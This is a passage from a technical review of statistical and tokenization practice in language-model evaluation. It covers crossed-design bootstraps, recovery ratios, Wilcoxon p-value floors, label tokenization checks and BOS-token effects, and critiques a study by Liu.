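where μ is the overall average, a is the effect of the row, b the effect of the column, and ε whatever is left. With S seeds and I items, the average of a full table has variance

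σ_a² / S + σ_b² / I + σ_ε² / (S × I)

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples the rows and columns separately, then keeps the cells where they meet. If a seed is drawn twice and an item three times, their cell counts six times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018). The method doesn't require estimates of the three variances.

The pigeonhole bootstrap is approximate and tends to overestimate the variance, which makes the interval too wide. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, even for a simple average of a full table. The pigeonhole bootstrap counts the leftover variance, σ_ε², about three times because it contributes to differences between rows, columns and individual cells. This overcounting has little effect unless the leftover variation dominates.

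The size of these differences is easy to work out for a made-up study with ten seeds and 20 items, in which σ_a² and σ_b² are both 0.04 and σ_ε² is 0.16. The average standard errors would be about:

| What the bootstrap resamples | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 200 results, as if independent | 0.034 |
| Items | 0.052 |
| Seeds | 0.066 |
| Seeds and items (pigeonhole) | 0.088 |
| Correct value for new seeds and new items | 0.082 |

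Resampling seeds understates the error by about a fifth here, and the pigeonhole bootstrap overstates it by 6%. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap becomes valid as the numbers of rows and columns grow, but this gives little assurance with only ten seeds.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) applied the same resampling to language models, under the name Multi-Bootstrap. It released 25 versions of BERT, an older model, each trained with a different seed. One experiment tried to reduce gender bias by adding training text with swapped pronouns. It compared continuing to train an existing model with training a new one from scratch. The bias score, measured over 60 occupations, was 0.064 lower for the models trained from scratch.

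Resampling only seeds gave p = 0.005 for this difference, resampling only occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement that might well disappear with other occupations.

The Multi-Bootstrap also handles two kinds of comparison differently. When a treatment starts from an existing model, the treated and untreated versions share a seed, and each resample uses the same seeds and examples for both. With this method, the paper found that continued training reduced the bias score by 0.162 (p = 0.001). When the two sets of models come from separate training runs, seed 3 in one set has no connection with seed 3 in the other, so the method draws seeds separately for each set but uses the same examples for both.

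A similar-looking method resamples the seeds, then resamples the items separately within each drawn seed. This suits a nested design, where each seed has its own items. In a crossed design, where the seeds share the same items, it treats an item's difficulty as new random noise for each drawn seed, so the difficulty largely averages out over the seeds. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used this method on cases that its models shared, and states that the method corrects for the main source of dependence but isn't a full crossed resample.

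A study can sometimes avoid the choice by giving every test item its own demonstrations. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) resample whole prompts, each with up to twelve demonstrations and a query, and confirm each set of attention heads on a fresh draw of prompts. If every prompt is a separate draw from large pools of sentences, resampling whole prompts covers both the demonstrations and the test items in one step, but the researcher can no longer tell how much of the spread comes from the demonstrations.

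In a crossed design, what to resample depends on the claim. Liu's claim about identical labels covers descriptions that Liu didn't write, so the interval should come from resampling both seeds and items. Someone choosing a prompt for a fixed set of documents could reasonably resample seeds alone.

### Later replies on small samples

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using Miller's formulas with fewer than a few hundred items. The formulas rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. They simulated small benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. Intervals from clustered standard errors and the bootstrap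 also contained it less often than their nominal rate.

The failure is most obvious when every answer is wrong. If Qwen3-8B gets 0% with every seed in the garden-path condition, every resample also gives 0%, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the model might answer a new item correctly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, an older formula, for independent questions. For a single seed with 20 items all wrong, it runs from 0% to 16%. Liu's conclusion easily holds across that range, but reporting 0% with no uncertainty would be an overstatement.

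For clustered questions, they recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy and these accuracies vary around an overall one. The computer draws thousands of possible values for the overall accuracy and the amount of variation, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. In their clustered simulation, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size.

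The test favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the simulated accuracies came from the same distributions that the model assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those from the CLT. With five seeds, though, the assumed amount of scatter is bound to affect the answer strongly.

Their model has only one kind of cluster, so it doesn't cover seeds and items together. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives code for a regression with random effects for both, and uses a cluster bootstrap to check it. Researchers who prefer Miller's approach can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates clustered and paired standard errors from the output of common evaluation software.

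### The average of a ratio

Recovery needs extra care because it is a ratio, and the average of the items' ratios can be far from the ratio of their averages. Consider two items:

| | Corrupted | Patched | Control | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Item 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 200% |

The average of the two ratios is 150%, while the ratio of the averages is (0.40 + 0.06) / (0.40 + 0.03) = 107%. The average of the ratios is higher because it gives the second item, which had lost almost nothing, the same weight as the first.

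Liu's two figures, 98.4% and 97.0%, are much closer together because few of the gaps were small. The average gap was 0.39, and nine out of ten were above 0.20. In a study with weaker effects, the two calculations could easily lead to different conclusions about whether a patch works.

The ratio of averages is usually safer because it gives the share of the total lost probability that the patch restores, and items with tiny gaps hardly affect it. The average of ratios is reasonable if every item has a substantial gap and the question is about the typical item. A paper has to state which one it uses and its rule for leaving items out.

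In every resample, the bootstrap should recompute whichever version the researcher chose and keep each seed's corrupted, patched and control runs together. For the ratio of averages, this means summing the numerators and denominators separately over all drawn seeds, then dividing once.

### How far to trust Liu's interval

Liu calculated the interval for recovery, 84.2% to 111.7%, by resampling the 20 seeds 5,000 times. There were 400 observations, so each seed must have had 20 items. The interval's width implies a bootstrap standard error of 7 points, and so a standard deviation across seeds of about 32 points. A single seed could easily have given a recovery of 70% or 130%.

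Liu warns in a footnote that with 10 to 20 clusters the intervals may be slightly too narrow, but argues that the effects are too large for this to matter. Liu is right on both points, since a *t* interval calculated from the same standard deviation would run from about 83% to 113%. Liu's intervals can also support comparisons. The best three layers of Llama-3.2-1B recovered 41.9%, with an interval of 37% to 47%, which is far below the interval for Pythia-1B.

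The larger omission is variation among the items. If the 20 items' recoveries, each averaged over the seeds, had a standard deviation of 30 points, including this variation would raise the standard error from 7 to almost 10 points and widen the interval to about 79% to 117%. The actual standard deviation might be smaller or larger, and anyone could calculate it from the item-level probabilities that Liu promises to release.

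Liu also calls the patched probability "statistically indistinguishable" from the control. The interval includes both 85% and 100%, so the data are also compatible with a patch that leaves 15% of the gap open.

Bootstrapping the final result does not account for the choice of layers. Liu tried all 560 combinations of three layers, and the chosen three ranked second with a recovery of 113.5%. To check the result, Liu divided the 20 seeds into four groups of five. The one group that shared seeds with the search had a recovery of 116.8%, while the other three averaged 98.2%. A gap like this would be expected if the search seeds had helped the combination rank so high, but chance could also produce a gap of this size between groups of five seeds.

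The average over all four groups is 102.9%. Every seed belongs to exactly one group, so the average should be 98.4% if it came from the same seeds, items, layers and formula as the main result. Something in the calculation must have changed, and Liu doesn't mention what.

### A p-value at its lowest possible value

Liu reports p < 0.002 for the accuracy gaps in all twelve combinations of model and task, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two conditions for each seed, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the conditions were equivalent, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive.

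With ten seeds, the differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 1,024 = 0.00195. That is just below the 0.002 in Liu's table, which suggests that all ten differences had the same sign in every combination.

Such a p-value is good evidence that the effect has a consistent direction over seeds, but it doesn't measure the effect's size. Ten differences between 0.1 and 1 percentage points would give the same 0.00195 as ten between 64 and 100. The p-value also can't show that the effect is stronger in one task than in another, since every task already has the minimum p-value. Judging the effect's size or comparing it between tasks requires the gaps and their intervals. Like the bootstrap over seeds, the test holds the items fixed.

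The minimum p-value becomes a practical problem when a study corrects for many tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with eight tests and ten seeds, the smallest corrected value is 8 × 0.00195 = 0.0156. Yet Liu reports p < 0.008 after correcting for eight tests in an experiment with ten seeds per condition. This is possible if the tests were one-sided, which Liu doesn't state, because the minimum is then 8 / 1,024 = 0.0078. It is also possible if the pairs were individual items rather than seeds.

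Liu reports a corrected p-value of 4.7 × 10⁻²⁴ for the layer at which the two conditions begin to diverge inside Llama-3.2-1B, but that value can't have come from seeds. If this is also a signed-rank test, a p-value that small requires at least 79 pairs, and Liu never mentions more than 20 seeds. The test must have treated items under the same seed as independent, a mistake that the bootstrap over seeds avoids. The two conditions may well diverge at that layer, but the p-value greatly exaggerates the evidence. Even if all 20 seeds had agreed, an exact two-sided test would have given 0.000002 before correction.

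## Checking that each label is the token you think it is

Suppose a study classifies film reviews as "very positive" or "very negative", and its script scores only the first token of each label. Both scores are P(very), so the labels tie on every review. If the script breaks ties in favor of the first label, "very positive", it will report 100% accuracy on positive reviews and 0% on negative ones. Ten new seeds will give the same figures, their bootstrap intervals will have zero width, and a rerun will match bit for bit.

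The only way to find this error is to look at the tokens. It makes sense to do that first, because the check takes seconds and a wrong token makes every later number meaningless.

Real cases can be harder to spot. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would get a multiple-choice question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable token was one of those letters. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring method rescales the five probabilities to sum to 1, so it still returned a normal-looking forecast.

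In a larger test with three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUC of 0.493. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615.

### How a tokenizer splits a label

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes or characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, and adds that pair as a new token. After tens of thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens, while rare words are still split into several.

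Before counting pairs, the program normally splits the text at spaces and leaves each space attached to the word after it. The vocabulary can therefore contain separate tokens for " dog" with a space and "dog" without one. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The model gives each token its own probability, so a script that looks up the wrong one gets a plausible number and no error message.

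The IDs also differ between tokenizers. Liu lists them for the five nonsense labels, each encoded with its leading space:

| Label | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| foo | 17374 | 15586 |
| bar | 2534 | 3703 |
| vex | 49322 | 84265 |
| nit | 12389 | 25719 |
| orb | 36391 | 37466 |

The Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers use byte-level BPE, which treats a space as an ordinary byte. Llama 2 and the first Mistral models use SentencePiece, a library that turns each space into a visible marker and, by default, adds a space at the start of any text it receives. Mistral's *Boundaries and Token Healing* warns that SentencePiece adds this space on every call, so a prompt encoded in two pieces gets an extra space in the middle.

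The same line of code can therefore check different tokens in different models. Encoding "dog" gives the token without a leading space in byte-level BPE, but the token with one in SentencePiece. Encoding " dog" is correct for byte-level BPE, but SentencePiece adds a second space and may split the text into two tokens.

Numeric labels need extra care because some tokenizers separate a digit from the space before it, so " 1" becomes a space token followed by "1". Every numeric label then begins with the same token. On Phi-3, all five of Guo and colleagues' forecast options shared a first token, so first-token scores couldn't distinguish them.

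### The check, step by step

A full check has four steps:

1. Encode each label with its leading space and without special tokens (such as BOS), and require exactly one token.
2. Decode that token and confirm that it gives the label back. This catches tokenizers that change capital letters or replace an unknown word with a placeholder.
3. Confirm that all the labels have different IDs.
4. Encode the whole prompt with the label attached. The last token must be the label, and the tokens before it must be the same as when the prompt is encoded alone.

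The fourth step also settles the difference between the two kinds of tokenizer, because any space that SentencePiece adds goes at the start of the prompt in both encodings. This function combines it with the others:

```python
def label_ids(tok, prompt, labels):
    enc = lambda s: tok.encode(s, add_special_tokens=False)
    before = enc(prompt)            # ends in ":", no space
    ids = []
    for label in labels:
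        full = enc(prompt + " " + label)
        assert full[:-1] == before, label
        assert tok.decode(full[-1:]).strip() == label
        ids.append(full[-1])
    assert len(set(ids)) == len(labels)
    return ids
```

Liu runs the first step before every experiment. Each of the thirteen labels, from "dog" and "cat" to "orb", was a single token in four tokenizer families. But this check encodes the label by itself, so it can't detect a problem where the prompt meets the label. In the table below, only the first prompt passes the fourth step. The last three prompts come from *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

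| End of the prompt | Text to score | Tokens when encoded together |
|---|---|---|
| `sticks:` | `" dog"` | `":"`, `" dog"` |
| `sticks: ` (with a space) | `"dog"` | `":"`, `" dog"` |
| `natural language processin` | `"g"` | …, `" processing"` |
| `def main()` | `":"` | …, `"():"` |
| `是` ("is") | `"一个"` ("a") | `"是一个"` |

In the second row, the prompt by itself ends with a token for the space, which the tokenizer would have joined to "dog" in ordinary text. Checking " dog" in isolation gives the same reassuring result for the first two rows.

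### Why a moved boundary changes the probabilities

*SuperBPE* (2025) explains the effect with a tiny language. Suppose the training text consists of the strings AA, AB and BB in equal numbers, and the vocabulary has the tokens A, B and AB. The tokenizer always encodes the string AB as one token, so the token B never follows the token A. The model therefore learns that B cannot follow A, although half the strings that start with A continue with B.

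The same thing happens in real models. After "natural language processin", Llama-3.2-1B gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer encodes "processing" as one token, so the pieces "process" and "in" are evidence that the next letter is not "g". The whole phrase is about 30 million times as probable when "processing" is one token as when it is split before the "g".

Xu and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying the first part of the repetition. When that part ended at a word boundary inside a token, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 15% of Chinese cases and 5% of code cases. Moving the cut back to the nearest token boundary raised these rates to 94% and 88%. Larger models did no better, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer usually splits text.

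English prompts usually avoid this if they end in a complete word or punctuation mark and the label starts with a space, because most tokenizers never form a token across a space. SuperBPE is an exception, since its tokens can span several words. In Chinese, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer.

Some methods repair a bad boundary while the model is running. Token healing removes the prompt's last token and requires the next generated token to start with the removed text. With Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy to 99% in Chinese, 83% in German and 94% in code. ByteSampler, which considers every valid way to tokenize the end of the prompt, reached 100% in all three. For a few-shot study, changing the prompt is simpler than using either method.

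Liu's main results are probably safe, because the prompts end in punctuation and the labels follow after a space. Liu's test of five prompt formats on three Pythia models also gives indirect evidence, since the label in the demonstrations always had a probability above 0.88. If the script had looked up the wrong version of "cat", most of that probability would have been on a different token.

Another useful check is to count how often each label's ID appears in the encoded prompt. With eight "cat" demonstrations, the ID for " cat" should appear eight times. This matters for Liu's claim that models choose among the tokens in the label position, because anyone studying copying has to score the token that the model could copy.

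### The space after "Answer:"

A multiple-choice prompt often ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Some studies put a space after the colon and score "D", while others omit the space and score " D". *Mind the Gap* compared the two methods on 15 open-weight models, with no demonstrations in the main test.

On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 fields, every model scored higher with the space attached to the letter. The gains ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral 7B to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and were statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models. These are the top two:

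| Model | Space in the prompt, score "D" | Space in the label, score " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The space therefore determines which model ranks first. The two models were nearly tied, so a small change in scores was enough to reverse their order, but leaderboards often rank models on differences of this size.

Some effects on other datasets were much larger. The biggest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text lists this gain under HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but the results table shows a gain of that size on TruthfulQA, from 63.3% to 75.0%.

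Five demonstrations didn't remove the effect, even though they used the same tokens as the final answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% with the space in the prompt and 65.8% with it in the label. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the gain fell to half a point and was no longer significant. Numeric labels gave identical results, because the digit is a separate token either way.

Moving the space also affected accuracy more than reordering the options did. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied by about one point across six orders, while moving the space changed it by 1.5 to 2.5 points in each order.

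Scoring the token that would appear in ordinary text seems to matter more than matching the one in the list of options. Each letter in the list starts a line, so the matching token is "D" without a space, which is a reason to score that version. *Mind the Gap* tested this by adding a space before each letter in the list, so that " D" became the matching token. If matching the list mattered more, the gain from scoring " D" should have grown, but it fell from 2.5 points to 1.4.

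### How much probability the labels have

A label can pass all four steps even though the model is about to write something else. Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of the labels' first tokens, counting each distinct token once. They call this sum the option mass and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. The check doesn't require correct answers and takes almost no extra compute, since the model has already produced the probabilities.

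In Liu's experiment with mixed nonsense labels, from a third to more than half of the probability was on tokens other than the five labels. Listing the ten most probable tokens would show whether those other tokens were variants of the labels, such as "Foo" or "foo" without a space, or unrelated words.

Scores can still be useful when the option mass is low. Liu also ran a test with four labels (dog, cat, bird and fish) and no demonstrations. The right label had an average probability of 0.2% in Llama-3.2-1B and less than 0.1% in Pythia-1B. The models were unlikely to name an animal, but they usually ranked the right label above the other three, with an accuracy of 95% for Llama and 80% for Pythia.

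Guo and colleagues found something similar in lm-polygraph, a library that estimates how confident a model is in its own answer. By default, it reads the probability of "True" at a position where the Qwen3 models usually write a letter. That estimate was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, although the median combined probability of the two words on MMLU was about one in eight billion or less. The forecasts in the first experiment stayed at chance after the same kind of rescaling, so only a comparison with known answers can show whether rescaling has helped.

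Option mass can be high even when the model isn't choosing an option, because "A" can be a label or the first word of a sentence that starts "A good answer would be". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this problem first-token misinterpretation. The easiest way to find it is to read a few dozen of the model's full answers.

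### Labels of several tokens

When a label has several tokens, t₁ to tₙ, its probability follows from the chain rule:

P(label) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor also depends on the prompt. The researcher appends the label to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads each label token's probability at the position before that token.

Liu's test with "very positive" and "very negative" shows why every factor matters. In Pythia-1B, when all the demonstrations said "very negative", the averages were P(very) = 0.815 and P(positive | very) = 0.057. The probability of the whole label "very positive" was therefore about

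0.815 × 0.057 = 0.046

When all the demonstrations said "very positive", the same calculation gives 0.766 × 0.795 = 0.609. The full label is about thirteen times as probable. A script that scored only the first token would report a small fall, from 0.815 to 0.766, and conclude that the demonstrations hardly mattered. (Both products are approximate, because multiplying two averages is not the same as averaging the products for each item.)

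Liu concludes from this experiment that models copy the format of the labels, since P(very) was between 0.74 and 0.98 in all three models whenever the demonstrations used "very", and close to zero when they used only "positive". Liu also concludes that models copy the labels' polarity.

The evidence for the second conclusion comes mainly from the "very positive" condition. With balanced demonstrations, P(positive | very) was 0.316 in Pythia-1B and 0.001 in Qwen3-8B. Liu says the models handle polarity correctly with balanced demonstrations, so the test reviews must have been mostly negative. "Very negative" demonstrations therefore point to the right answer and can't show an override. The override shows in the "very positive" condition, where P(positive | very) rose to 0.795 in Pythia-1B and 0.850 in Qwen3-8B.

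If two labels share their first token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do, P(very) is a factor in both labels' probabilities and cancels out when they are compared. To choose between them, the researcher can put "very" at the end of the prompt and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". P(very) is still needed to judge whether the model would use that format at all.

With labels of different lengths, the product favours the short ones. The usual correction, dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that this can favour long labels whose endings are easy to predict. With made-up probabilities, the two rules disagree like this:

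| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Business & Finance | 0.10, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

"Business & Finance" scores highest under the second rule because "&" and "Finance" are almost certain once the model has written "Business". Their high probabilities provide little evidence about whether the text is about business.

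Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore divide the geometric mean by the score that the same label gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". They tested this with five demonstrations on eight datasets, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results included:

| Dataset | Product | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, corrected |
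|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77 kinds of customer query) | 37.8 | 36.3 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 (150 kinds of request) | 55.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 83.8 | 85.3 | 78.0 |
| Average of all eight | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 |

The correction helps most when there are many labels and the demonstrations show only a few of them. It made results worse on AG News, where the demonstrations already covered all four topics. An experiment like Liu's is closer to AG News. Accuracy on long labels is hard to reproduce if a paper doesn't state its scoring rule, since the choice of rule can change the result by more than 20 points.

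Researchers who can choose the labels can avoid this issue by giving them all the same number of tokens, because the product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities are then always highest for the same label. The labels must be equal in length within each tokenizer in the study, because tokenizers split text differently. Banking77's labels, for example, average 3.5 tokens in Llama 3.1 and 3.75 in GPT-J.

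One label may also be the beginning of another, as "card" is of "card arrival". The shorter label's product of token probabilities is then always at least as high, because the longer label's product is the same number multiplied by the probabilities of its remaining tokens. Scoring the line break after each label as part of the label solves this.

### Single-token labels or whole sequences

Many researchers avoid these complications by using only single-token labels. Each label then has one probability at one position, so scores need no length correction, and no model is at a disadvantage because its tokenizer splits a label. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), almost all research on models' internal mechanisms uses tasks with single-token answers.

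Labels of more than one token also complicate activation patching. With a two-token label, the researcher has to run the model on the first token before scoring the second, and decide whether to patch at the first token's position as well. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* distinguishes measuring a patch's effect on each token, which shows where in the answer a component matters, from measuring its effect on the whole answer, which shows whether the component matters overall. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses only the first token of a multi-token answer, which is reasonable if the answers differ in that token. With the labels "very positive" and "very negative", this method would miss a patch that changed only the polarity.

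The drawback is that words with their own token in every vocabulary are usually common, and common words have associations. "Foo" and "bar", for example, are stock placeholder names in computer code, so a model trained on a lot of code may not treat them as nonsense. This doesn't seem to have mattered much in Liu's experiment. BPE vocabularies generally give lower numbers to more common tokens. In Llama's vocabulary, "bar" is 3703 and "vex" is 84265, yet each of the five labels received roughly 8% to 13% of the probability.

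Many useful labels can't be single tokens, though. Earlier studies replaced "very positive" with "great" and "very negative" with "terrible", but no single word distinguishes Banking77's "card arrival" from its "card delivery estimate". A study that uses only single-token labels doesn't show whether its conclusion holds for tasks like Banking77.

Gao and Gao instead score every label over its full token sequence. Their measure is again a margin, but between whole labels:

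margin = log P(correct label) − log P(other label)

The formula works for labels of any length, so the same code can handle single-token and multi-token labels. Their study hardly tests this, because every label except "zorp" is a single token in all three tokenizers. They also report that the first token of a two-token label carries the class information. This suggests that the mechanism they describe might extend to longer labels, but one label is little evidence for that.

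To settle the dispute, someone could run the same experiment with both kinds of label. In Liu's task, they would replace "dog" and "cat" with less common animals, some with one-token names and some with two-token names that differ in the first token. They would keep the test items and seeds the same wherever possible, score full sequences, and bootstrap the difference between the two accuracy gaps. Names that are one token for Llama and two for Pythia would be especially useful, because the number of tokens changes while the word stays the same.

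If the two gaps differ by no more than a few points, experiments can use single-token labels for convenience without affecting the conclusion. If two-token labels weaken the collapse substantially, Liu's conclusion applies only to labels the model can produce in one step. The "very positive" results make the first outcome more likely, but those labels also share a first word and have an unusual format, so they don't isolate the effect of token count.

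## Whether to put a beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt

The same prompt can start differently in two programs even if it passes every label check. One library may give Pythia-1B only the text, while another puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before it, which only marks where a text begins.

A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is useful when a study scores whole texts. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can't give the first word a probability unless something comes before it. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, puts a BOS token before each sentence so that every word can be scored. This also matches the training data, where every document followed a BOS token. A few-shot study scores only the label at the end, so it doesn't need the token for this purpose. The token can still change the result, because models treat the first position differently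 from all others.

### Attention sinks and very large activations

At each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. A head with nothing useful to copy must still assign this weight, and often gives it to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in a typical prompt.

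One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink works. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token. The BOS token's value vector (the information that the head copies) is shorter than any other token's, so the head adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to avoid over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information between tokens, so after many layers their activations could become too similar to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. It affected the other tokens much more when the prompt had no BOS token. This fits the theory, but if Gemma always had a BOS token in training, some of the extra spread may come from the unfamiliar input.

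A model can recognize the first position because the first token can attend only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the expected squared length of an attention head's output as

α² + (1 − α²) × Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the weight on token i, and α measures how far the value vectors point in a common direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Each value vector has length 1. The first token puts all its weight on itself, so its output also has length 1. If α is 0.6, the output of a token that attends equally to ten tokens has a squared length of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.424, so its length is 0.65. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token, the measured output length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th.

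The model then amplifies this difference. Within two layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, produce a very long vector at the first position. This vector points in almost the same direction for every prompt, and the later layers use it as the sink.

Without a BOS token, the prompt's first word usually becomes the attention sink. In an experiment like Liu's, that word comes from whichever demonstration the seed puts first, so changing the seed also changes the token in the sink's position.

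### What removing the token does

The damage depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million weights in several ways, then tested each with and without a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. The third column gives the share of attention heads that put, on average, at least 30% of their attention on the first token.

| Training | Start of the test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
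|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS, end-of-text marker between documents | Marker | 65% | 2.69 |
| | Text | 65% | 2.70 |
| BOS before each document, no attention across documents | BOS | 83% | 2.67 |
| | Text | 50% | 2.68 |
| BOS always in first position | BOS | 91% | 2.69 |
| | Text | 0% | 7.56 |

A loss of 2.69 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 7%, while a loss of 7.56 means about 0.05%. Only the model trained with BOS always in first position failed without it. The model in the middle rows probably worked without BOS because many of its training sequences began partway through a document, with no BOS token at the start.

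Released models show smaller effects. Peng and colleagues tested several on web text of up to 64 tokens. Removing the BOS token raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B from 3.22 to 3.32 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.66 to 2.79. For the 1B model, this means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 10%. From the third layer on, the 1B model's attention sink was almost as strong without the BOS token as with it.

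In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, removing BOS reduced the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, yet the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39. Losing the sink therefore doesn't always make predictions worse, and researchers have to measure how BOS affects the result they care about. Neither study measured few-shot accuracy after removing BOS from a trained model. A change that affects "dog" and "cat" equally would leave accuracy the same, while a smaller one that favours "cat" could reduce it.

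### Which programs add it

Llama 3 tokenizers add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token by default. The Pythia tokenizer defines one but doesn't add it, and the Qwen3.5 tokenizer doesn't define one, according to Liu's appendix.

A model's family or architecture is a poor guide to whether its tokenizer adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In the forum post *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default*, khaimai reports that Phi-3-mini's tokenizer adds the token but Phi-3-medium's doesn't. SmolLM2 has a Llama-like architecture, but viktoroo found in *Is there no BOS token?* that its tokenizer turns "test" into the single ID 2129. Llama 3's tokenizer gives two IDs, 128000 (its BOS token) and 1985. A script that takes the first ID as the label's token would therefore look up BOS for every Llama 3 label.

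TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, turns on the setting `prepend_bos` unless the user or the model's configuration turns it off (annotated source code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026). The library checks whether the tokenizer already adds a BOS token, then adds or removes one to match the setting.

TransformerLens also applies this default to models that never had a BOS token in training. Its developers explain that attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and lose information from the token there, so adding BOS seems to give better results. If the tokenizer doesn't define a BOS token, the library uses the end-of-text token instead.

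The same string can therefore become two inputs. Liu's label " foo" has the ID 17374 in Pythia's vocabulary:

| Program, with default settings | What Pythia receives for " foo" |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers, the usual library for running open models | 17374 |
| TransformerLens | BOS, 17374 |

The rule applies only to text. If the researcher passes a list of token IDs, TransformerLens doesn't add anything.

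Even within TransformerLens, two functions can handle the beginning-of-sequence token differently. Version 3 recommends loading models with the new TransformerBridge. Its `forward()` function, which returns probabilities, follows the usual rule for text. Its `generate()` function, which writes answers, accepts `prepend_bos` but ignores it and uses the tokenizer's default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. TransformerLens' migration guide nevertheless lists `generate` among the functions that work as before. A researcher who reads P(dog) with one function and checks the written answer with the other should compare the token IDs first.

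### The ambiguity in Liu's Pythia results

Liu states that all models ran with their native tokenization and that no beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token was manually added or removed. In that case, Pythia-1B would have received no BOS token. But Liu ran the mechanistic experiments on Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B in TransformerLens, which adds a BOS token to text by default, and doesn't say whether that default was turned off.

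Both statements can be true. Liu may have set `prepend_bos` to `False`, or passed in token IDs from Pythia's own tokenizer. "No manual insertion" could also just mean that Liu's code didn't add the token, and TransformerLens may have added it instead. The description is ambiguous, but it isn't evidence of an error.

The collapse in accuracy doesn't depend on whether the prompt starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, because it occurs both in Llama models, which get one, and in Qwen3.5 models, which don't. The recovery of 98.4% might depend on it, because Liu patched the attention output at the last token, and that output includes whatever the heads copied from the first position.

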